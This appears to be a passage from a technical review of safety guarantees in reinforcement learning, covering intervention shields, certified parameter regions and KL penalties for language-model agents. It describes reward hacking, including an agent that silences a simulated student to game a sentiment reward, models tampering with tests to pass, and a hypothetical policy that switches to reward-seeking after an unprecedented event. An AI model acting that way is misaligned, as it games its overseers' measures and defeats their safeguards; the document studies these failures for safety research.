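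Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random 20 × 20 grids with 50 decisions per episode, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. An agent that ignored safety took 26.8 unsafe actions on average, and one that checked only the current action took 3.3. LoBiSaRL took none, but it earned 76% of the reward of the agent that ignored safety, while the agent that checked only the current action earned 86%. Observing no unsafe actions on 100 grids is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per grid.

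The test's safety labels also came from the kind of model the algorithm assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong. In the numerical example, if d is twice what the developer believed, the score could fall to 7, which would make a violation at each decision 2.7 times as likely. A sudden drop in the floor would be worse. If one centimeter separates a safe move from a fatal one, a correct Lipschitz constant has to be very large, and the agent can hardly deviate. If the constant is too small, the agent could drive over the edge while its calculated margin is still positive.

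### The intervention bound

The developer can supply a rule that identifies dangerous deviations, instead of limiting every deviation. *SAILR*, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, applies such a rule as a shield during training and removes the shield at deployment.

The shield needs a backup policy, such as braking to a stop, and an estimate of the risk of each action if the backup policy takes over afterward. When the agent proposes an action, the shield subtracts the backup policy's risk in that state from the action's risk. This difference is the advantage from the performance-difference lemma, with the backup policy as the reference. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the shield blocks the action and uses the backup policy's action instead.

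If the robot is likely to crash whatever it does, a limit on total risk would block every action. The advantage rule blocks only actions that are riskier than following the backup policy.

Let p1′ be the violation probability of the new policy with the shield on. Let q be the probability that the new policy, running without the shield, chooses at least one action in an episode that the shield would have blocked. Then

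p1 ≤ p1′ + q.

To prove this, we split the unsafe episodes of the unshielded policy π1 into two groups. Episodes that contain a blockable action have a total probability of at most q. In the other episodes, the shield would allow every action. The shielded policy takes an allowed action whenever π1 proposes it, and may also take it when the backup policy chooses it, so it is at least as likely as π1 to take that action. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so each of these episodes is at least as likely with the shield as without it. Their total probability under π1 is therefore at most p1′.

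For the proof to work, the shielded policy must weight the backup policy by the probability that π1 proposes a blocked action. The paper's formula uses one minus that probability, which must be a mistake, because the shielded policy's probabilities would then generally not add up to 1.

This bound does not depend on how far the new policy has moved from the original one. Even if a robot acts differently at all 1,000 decisions of an episode, p1 is at most 0.003 when p1′ is 0.001 and only one episode in 500 contains a blockable action. The horizon now affects the bound through the number of opportunities to trigger the shield. If each decision has a one-in-100,000 chance of triggering it, q is about 1% over 1,000 decisions.

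The developer can measure q with the shield on, because the shielded and unshielded policies behave identically until the first intervention. An unsafe unshielded episode either contains an action the shield would block or reaches a violation without one, so p1 is at most the probability that a shielded episode contains an intervention or a violation. If about 3,000 shielded episodes contain neither, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that p1 is at most 0.001. Testing the unshielded policy directly would take the same number of clean episodes, but testing with a good shield is safer.

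### Training without the shield's help

A policy that relies on the shield would be dangerous without it. SAILR therefore penalizes each intervention during training and treats it as the end of the episode. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to avoid interventions.

If the penalty is 1, the discounted version of q is at most the gap between the trained policy's return in this modified task and the best possible return. The policy's return is its reward before any intervention minus the expected penalty, which is the discounted q. Replacing its blocked actions with allowed ones would remove the penalty without losing any of that reward, so the best possible return is higher by at least the discounted q.

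This argument requires at least one allowed action in every state. Suppose one route gives an immediate reward of 1 but leads to a state where the shield blocks every action. With a penalty of 1 and discounting, taking that route still gives a positive return. If the alternative gives no reward, the best policy takes the route and relies on the shield every time.

*SAILR* was also sensitive to this condition in practice. In one task, a simulated half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a height range as it ran. A simple shield that predicted the height one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the shield, probably because some states had no allowed action. A shield that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that were safe at deployment. Training with it also caused orders of magnitude fewer violations than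 training with Constrained Policy Optimization or a method that adjusts a penalty for cost.

### When the intervention rule is wrong

The inequality p1 ≤ p1′ + q holds for any intervention rule, because a poor rule increases p1′. The developer needs an accurate rule to keep p1′ small. If the threshold is zero and the risk estimates are exact, no allowed action is riskier than the backup policy's average choice, so the shielded policy is at least as safe as the backup policy at any horizon.

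Errors bring the horizon back. An allowed action may add as much risk as the threshold plus the error in the estimates, and this can happen at every decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves that the discounted violation probability can exceed the estimate at the start by at most

(threshold + slack) / (1 − γ).

The slack is the largest amount by which an action's estimated risk can fall below the risk implied by the estimates one step later. If every estimate is within 0.0005 of the exact value, the slack can be about 0.001. With γ = 0.99, that can raise the limit by as much as 0.1.

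A test with a simulated point robot shows how a safety margin can compensate for a wrong model. The robot had to follow a circular path without leaving a narrower region, and its shield predicted braking with a model that assumed half the robot's true mass. When only boundary crossings counted as costs in the shield, violations kept accumulating and training became unstable. SAILR did better than the rival methods when the cost began to rise before the robot reached the boundary.

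### Certifying a region of network parameters

A shielded policy can still have a small risk at every decision. If that risk is exactly zero, the length of the episode doesn't matter. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) aim to guarantee that an agent that has learned one task still never makes an unsafe choice in it after training on another. They contrast this with the ratio limit of Cloete and colleagues, which gives a bound that becomes uninformative in long episodes.

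The developer labels every state-action pair in the original task, marking an action "unsafe" if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The agent acts greedily, always taking the action with the highest probability under its policy. If that action is safe in every safety-critical state, an episode that starts in a safe state stays safe, however long it lasts.

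To guarantee this for many policies at once, SafeAdapt gives each network parameter an interval around its original value. Together, the intervals form a box, which Anisimov and colleagues call a Rashomon set. Interval bound propagation then computes the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, ending with the scores that determine the action probabilities.

For example, suppose a safe action's score is 2 × u and an unsafe action's score is 2 × v, with u = 1 and v = 0.5 in the original network. If each parameter can change by up to 0.2, the safe score is at least 1.6 and the unsafe score is at most 1.4, so every network in the box scores the safe action higher. The box must allow changes of less than 0.25, because at 0.25 both limits equal 1.5.

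For a state with k safe actions, the certificate checks that their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(k + 1), so the greedy choice is safe. To cover all states at once, SafeAdapt uses the largest k among the safety-critical states. This test is stricter than necessary. For example, if one safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the greedy choice is safe but the check fails.

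An optimizer searches for the largest box of parameter intervals that passes the check. The agent then trains on the new task with PPO, and after each update SafeAdapt moves any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint. The intervals stay fixed, so the certificate holds for any number of updates and any reward.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The comparison included ordinary PPO and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to parameters that were important for the original task. The table gives averages over ten runs after training on the new task.

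| Task and method | Safe choice in critical states, original task | Safe episodes, original task | Reward, original task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple 5 × 5, PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple 5 × 5, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
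| Poisoned Apple 5 × 5, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, PPO made the wrong choice in only 12% of the safety-critical states, but nine of its ten policies fell into a hole. The agent always takes the same action in the same state, so one wrong choice on its route is enough to make it fall. In Poisoned Apple, the wrong choices were in states that the agent didn't visit, so the certificate ruled out mistakes that would not have mattered in these episodes.

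The certificate does not protect performance, and an agent that stays safe by walking in circles would also satisfy it. The Poisoned Apple agent earned 1.96 on the original task before training on the new one, and less than half that after training with SafeAdapt.

On larger lakes with a different layout, SafeAdapt remained safe in the original task. It reached the new goal in every run on the 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 grids, but its success rate fell to 0.88 on the 8 × 8 grid. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the average over the stated ten runs cannot be 0.88. Seven successes in eight runs would round to 0.88, so two runs may be missing from the 8 × 8 results.

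### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee depends on every label being right. If the developer overlooks a hole, the greedy agent may walk into it in every episode, and the violation probability could be 1 instead of 0. The same can happen if the original environment changes so that an action labeled safe becomes dangerous.

Correct labels can also be too strict to use, because an action counts as safe only if its risk is exactly zero. The toy robot slips only when it hugs the hazard's edge, so the developer can label swinging wide as safe. If swinging wide carried even a one-in-a-million chance of slipping, both moves would have to be labelled unsafe and no certificate would be possible. Outside simulations, few actions near a hazard are free of risk.

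The certificate also assumes that the agent acts greedily, always taking its most probable action. In a state with three safe actions, the certificate requires their total probability to exceed 75%, so an agent that samples its actions could still choose an unsafe one almost a quarter of the time. Language models usually sample their tokens, and most agents sample their actions while exploring during training. The certificate also does not cover hazards in the new task, where the agent can fall into holes while it learns.

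The method needs a finite list of safety-critical states. An 8 × 8 grid with four moves has at most 256 position-action pairs to label, but a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has 2.5 billion possible contexts of just two tokens. A program can apply a simple rule such as "never step toward an adjacent hole" to a whole grid, but few safety requirements for text have such a rule. Interval bounds also become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the box and limits how much the policy can learn.

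Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed the optimization method that SafeAdapt uses. They used it to certify parameter regions for larger problems outside reinforcement learning, namely image classification, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages. Their certificate guarantees average performance on an earlier task, such as a minimum accuracy, and allows for the error from estimating that average with a finite sample.

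An average of this kind still leaves a dependence on T. If a policy chooses safely in 99% of the states in a fixed dataset, and an episode visits states in the same proportions, the policy makes ten unsafe choices on average over 1,000 decisions. Further training can also lead the agent to states that are rare in the dataset, where the average guarantees very little. SafeAdapt avoids both problems by requiring a safe choice in every safety-critical state, so it needs the complete list of those states.

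## What a KL penalty guarantees for language-model agents

SafeAdapt needs a complete list of dangerous states, and nobody can write one for a language model. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly use a simpler safeguard. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence from it. The reference model is the base policy π0, and training maximizes

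average reward − β × KL(π1 from π0),

where β is a coefficient that the developer chooses and the divergence runs from new to base.

### From tokens to episodes

By the KL chain rule, K for a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. For an agent that uses tools, the sum includes every token the model writes during the episode, but not the tokens in search results or error messages.

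If the KL divergence averages 0.001 nats per token, K is 1 for a 1,000-token answer and 100 for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens. When p0 is one in a million, the kl inequality no longer rules out any violation probability, even 1, once K reaches 13.8 nats. This agent reaches that point after about 13,800 tokens.

Longer episodes usually raise p0 as well. If a single answer has a K of 0.01 and a p0 of one in a million, the kl inequality limits p1 to 0.16%. An episode of 100 such answers has a K of 1 and a p0 of about one in 10,000, and the limit rises to 15.5%.

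Some definitions of the penalty don't show this growth because they average over steps. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the penalty as the average divergence over the states the policy visits. That average can stay at 0.001 however long the episode gets.

### A price and a limit

A guarantee requires K to stay below a stated number. A penalty only subtracts from the reward as divergence grows, so training will still increase divergence if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

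The penalty limits the total KL divergence, K, but only loosely. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is β × K, and the trained model does at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Then β × K is at most the gain in average reward, which is at most 1, so K is at most 1/β.

*Where to Look* (2026), which trains models to move toward a target viewpoint, compares β values of 0.05 and 0.01, which imply limits of 20 and 100 nats. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses 0.001 in its first stage of training and 0.01 in its second, which imply limits of 1,000 and 100 nats. *iGRPO* (2026) concludes that developers can set β to zero with little loss of performance, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) does so, which means the penalty implies no limit. If p0 is one in a million, β must exceed 0.072 to rule out a p1 of 1, and must be about 12 to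 keep p1 below 1%.

Some training runs measure divergence from a reference policy that changes during training. In small controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty to its baseline method for divergence from a snapshot of the policy that generated the latest data. Without the penalty, training collapsed when the reward came only at the end. That is a good reason to use the penalty, but the penalty doesn't limit the policy's distance from the original model, which can grow with every snapshot.

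A KL penalty does lead to a useful limit if training is perfect and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that perfect training would produce. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is small, it is almost exactly the reference model restricted to its successful responses. If the reference model's success rate on a prompt is s, no response becomes more than 1/s times as likely, so K is at most ln(1/s) and p1 is at most p0/s. With s = 25%, the risk can at most quadruple, even if β is 0.001.

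The limit is much weaker for hard tasks. Suppose the reference model solves a programming task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes by tampering with the tests once in 10,000. The optimal policy then tampers in one attempt in 11, even though K is only 6.8 nats. The formula also assumes that the model's own text determines the outcome and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and training on one prompt changes the model's answers to others.

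### What different values of K permit

The table gives the largest p1 that the kl inequality allows.

| K for the whole episode | p0 = 0.001 | p0 = 10⁻⁶ | p0 = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 76% | 52% |
| 20 nats | no limit | no limit | 97% |

Useful safety targets require a much smaller K. If p0 is one in a million, K must be at most 0.0059 to keep p1 below one in 1,000, and at most 0.000014 to keep it below one in 100,000.

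A coefficient such as 0.001 can't be entered in this table because it sets how heavily divergence is penalized, not how much divergence occurs. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) enforced limits of 10 and 20 nats on the total divergence over a whole episode. If p0 is one in a million, the 10-nat limit allows a violation probability of up to 76%, and the 20-nat limit allows up to 100%.

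Behavior can change a lot with very little divergence. In *Where to Look*, training reduced the success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% with the larger KL penalty and to 9.4% with the smaller one. By the kl inequality, even the drop to 9.4% requires a K of only 0.08 nats. The rate of stopping errors, which the paper calls F-stop, rose from 2.4% to 10.9% with the larger penalty and to 23.5% with the smaller one.

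Quite different policies can also have similar KL values. *ReCo* (2026) compares two ways of training a small mathematics model and finds KL values on a similar scale. By the end of training, output entropy was 0.164 for one model and 0.041 for the other, so the second model's answers varied much less.

### A reference model that imitates people

A pretrained language model predicts what people would write. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal predictor can assign substantial probability to an action that the people it imitates would never take.

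The theorem concerns an imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the people's past behavior. It gives each program a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted average of those that fit the data. For any such program, there is a second one that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, then pursues reward by any means. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program has 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, and both fit the past data equally well.

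When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. A policy that always behaves this way afterward diverges from the imitator by at most about 0.69 × Δ nats. With Δ = 20, this bound is about 13.9 nats, even if the people being imitated would never have behaved this way.

More training data helps very little. It can rule out a program that changes its behavior after an event already seen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event not yet seen grows with the amount of data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

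The theorem is consistent with the kl inequality. If Δ is 20, the imitator's p0 for the bad behavior, once the event has occurred, is about one in a million, and 13.8 nats are enough to make such an unlikely event certain. Safe behavior by the people does not guarantee that p0 is small. Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it with probability 0.005, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from the new policy to the imitator is 0, and from people to the imitator it is about 0.005, but from the new policy to people it is infinite.

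The result assumes an ideal imitator that nobody can compute, and a real network may give the bad behavior a much lower or higher probability. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it, and the policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behavior. The size of Δ also matters. If the switch takes 200 bits, the formula gives 139 nats, and a budget of 20 nats might well exclude the switch.

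### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat, a copy of Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. They therefore built a network that can't exceed a set KL budget for the episode, and raised the budget gradually during training.

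An empty reply from the student was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages so that the student would do the same. The first few empty messages used much of the budget. Later ones used little, because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, it kept the chat silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

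When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without raising the budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. The average divergence per token fell even though the behavior did not get closer to the original, so that figure alone would have misled a developer.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty. It is weaker evidence about how far the agent moved from real human behavior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 would contain such a silent teacher. Since ln 22,000 is about 10, they infer that the agent diverges from the human data by more than 10 nats. This inference holds only if the agent is silent in almost every episode. If it were silent in half of them, the share of human conversations with a silent teacher would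 have to be below about one in two billion to imply the same divergence.

They also don't conclude that developers should give up the KL penalty. They prove that an agent limited by total variation distance instead would raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed reward, even if its base policy were perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that events with zero probability under the base policy still have zero probability under the agent's policy.

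### Rewards with extreme values

The critique in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns the reward instead of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They ask what happens if the measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ under the reference model. A reward above 1,000 then has probability 10⁻⁹. Raising this to 1%, by multiplying the probability of every such reward by the same factor, adds about 15 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A reward above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to one in 100,000 in the same way also adds about 15, but requires 0.0003 nats. The average reward can therefore rise without limit as K falls to zero. If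 the probability of a reward above t were e^−t instead, raising the same two probabilities to 1% and one in 100,000 would require about 10 nats each.

If the extreme rewards come from errors, the new policy's true value is no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but the policy they construct does about as well as the reference model on almost every episode. In the last example, it exploits an error once in 100,000 episodes. The KL inequality still limits the probability of that exploit, because a violation counts for at most 1. The failure the theorem describes threatens safety when the harm from a single episode has no practical upper limit, or when a developer takes high average reward and low K as proof that the model has improved.

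Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for high-scoring text and found a sequence that the chat model would almost never write. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a K of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, so the theorem doesn't apply to training on automatically checked answers.

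The paper's favorable theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value as well as light-tailed. A test suite that a model can tamper with violates the independence requirement, because the tampering itself earns the reward.

### Changes in the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that developers should limit changes in the states a policy visits instead of changes in its actions. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on saving money. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at a typical step, but over time the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

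They measure this drift with the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Their theorem uses χ² divergence, the average squared ratio under the base policy minus 1. (It equals exp(D_2) − 1, where D_2 is the Rényi divergence of order 2.) If the measured and true rewards have correlation c on the base policy's states and actions, then

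true gain ≥ (1/c) × [measured gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. For c = 0.9 and a measured gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 when χ² is 1, and the guarantee disappears when χ² reaches 5.3. The developer must know the correlation, and the new policy may not reach any combination that the base policy never reaches. The theorem bounds average reward, so it doesn't limit p1 unless the true reward counts violations.

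In the insulin simulation, the base policy scored −72,600 on the true reward. The best policy with a KL penalty on actions scored −73,400, and the best with a χ² penalty on occupancy scored −47,600. Occupancy penalties also did better in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and a small grid world. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure. They also had to train a second network to estimate the occupancy divergence, so the penalty did not guarantee that the divergence was small.

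Their criticism is right about averages but doesn't extend to totals. The action penalty they test is a discounted average per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corresponding total is 100 times that average, so 0.01 nats per step amounts to 1 nat. A small total K does guarantee a small change in occupancy, because the state and action at a randomly chosen moment are part of the episode, and their KL divergence can't exceed that of the whole episode.

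For a chatbot that gives one response, the two kinds of penalty coincide, because the whole response counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. The difference depends on how the developer defines the state. If the state includes all the text so far, two episodes with different wording never reach the same state, so every change in wording still counts toward the penalty. If the state includes only facts such as which files exist and which messages the agent has sent, harmless changes in wording don't count toward the penalty, but the developer must be sure that the state covers everything relevant to safety.

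The choice of χ² helps in either case. Applied to whole episodes, it gives

p1 ≤ p0 + √(χ² × p0 × (1 − p0)).

If p0 is one in a million and χ² is 1, p1 is at most 0.1%. A χ² of 1 also implies that K is at most 0.69 nats, but that limit on K alone would allow p1 to reach 6.8%. For rare violations, a limit on χ² therefore gives a tighter bound on p1 than the KL limit it implies. In the language-model test, where all the penalties applied to whole responses, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

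### Training on verifiable rewards

The most direct evidence for KL-penalized training comes from models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derive upper bounds on how much this training can change a model's safety, and measure the change.

In the paper's model, the language model first picks a "token path", a pattern of reasoning, and then writes a response that follows it. Each path has a fixed probability g of success and a fixed probability of being safe. Training changes only how often the model picks each path. At the exact optimum, training multiplies each path's probability by a weight, e^(g/β), and rescales. The change in the safety rate is the covariance between the paths' safety probabilities and their weights, divided by the average weight. If safety and success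 are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change.

Success has to be almost perfectly independent of safety when β is small. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for models with 7 billion parameters and 0.001 for models with 32 billion. Suppose 1% of paths are unsafe, and unsafe paths succeed 51% of the time while safe ones succeed 50%. With β = 0.001, an unsafe path gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a safe one, so the optimal policy takes unsafe paths 99.6% of the time.

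This sensitivity comes from the assumption that training can't change how the model follows a path. If training can reweight whole responses, the optimum is the reference model restricted to its successful responses, and the share of unsafe responses rises only from 1% to 1.02%. Real training lies between these two cases and stops before the optimum, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a slight link between success and harm is negligible or disastrous.

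For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues prove that the safety rate changes by at most √χ². In the example, this limit is 9.9, which is uninformative because a rate can't change by more than 1. Their proof replaces the average squared safety score with 1. Using the variance of the safety score instead keeps the factor p0 × (1 − p0) and gives the tighter bound above.

The measurements are more encouraging than the theory. Cho and colleagues gave models about 1,400 harmful requests from five datasets and used a classifier to judge the responses. Training on verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). The rate rose by an average of 24.8 points in two models that other developers had trained to imitate worked solutions.

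The rate rose in some models, which the average does not show. On the largest dataset, with 1,000 requests, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, or nearly four standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples. The largest decrease on that dataset was in a mathematics model, from 62.6% to 38.0%. A developer who starts from a fairly safe model should give more weight to the 32-billion-parameter model's result.

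The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% requires a K of only 0.016 nats, so even a strict KL limit might have allowed it. The main comparisons vary the training algorithm, the model's size and the type of problem, but not β, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed to the good results. The penalty was also computed on the mathematics and coding problems used in training, so it doesn't directly limit the divergence on harmful requests, which differ from those problems.

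All of these tests concern single responses, so they don't measure whether an agent that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still delete the wrong files on its fortieth tool call.

### The reference model's own risk

Every limit in the table depends on p0, the reference model's violation probability on the tasks the new model will face. The models that Cho and colleagues started from responded harmfully to between 5% and 76% of harmful requests, depending on the model and dataset, though the 5% figure comes from only 40 requests. If p0 is 10%, a model with a K of zero still commits violations 10% of the time, and a model with a K of 1 could commit them up to 69% of the time.

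These rates are for requests chosen to provoke harm, so p0 could be far lower in ordinary use, but a developer would have to test that. Showing with 95% confidence that p0 is at most one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a violation. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens per episode, that is 300 billion tokens, and the developer must reliably check every episode for violations. None of the language-model studies in this section measures p0 for an agent that uses tools.

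The choice of reference model matters too. Some developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model that has had no safety training, and a penalty then pulls the new model toward that model's behavior. The mathematics model with the 62.6% rate was one such starting point. Prinster and colleagues observe that developers usually treat the permitted divergence as a setting to tune, although they want to control the risk. Even the calibrated method of Prinster and colleagues starts from a reference policy that is already safe.

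Cohen and colleagues' theorem also makes clear that testing can miss a reference model that becomes dangerous only after an event that has never happened. Millions of ordinary test episodes can pass without a violation. The measured p0 is then correct for the tested tasks but may be much too low for the day the event first occurs.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference model, which would inherit the safety of the people it imitates. It keeps a set of plausible models of those people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The reference model uses 0.02 and 0.90. These add up to 0.92, and the remaining 0.08 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

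If the true model of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. A KL budget relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the people, so p0 can be the people's violation rate. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the developer sets the threshold for discarding models low enough.

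Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic set of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same risk. The agent would also need people on call to help it. The theory guarantees that the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, but the agent could still ask many times. For example, if the probability at step t were 1 divided by the square root of t, the agent would ask for help about 2,000 times in its first million steps.
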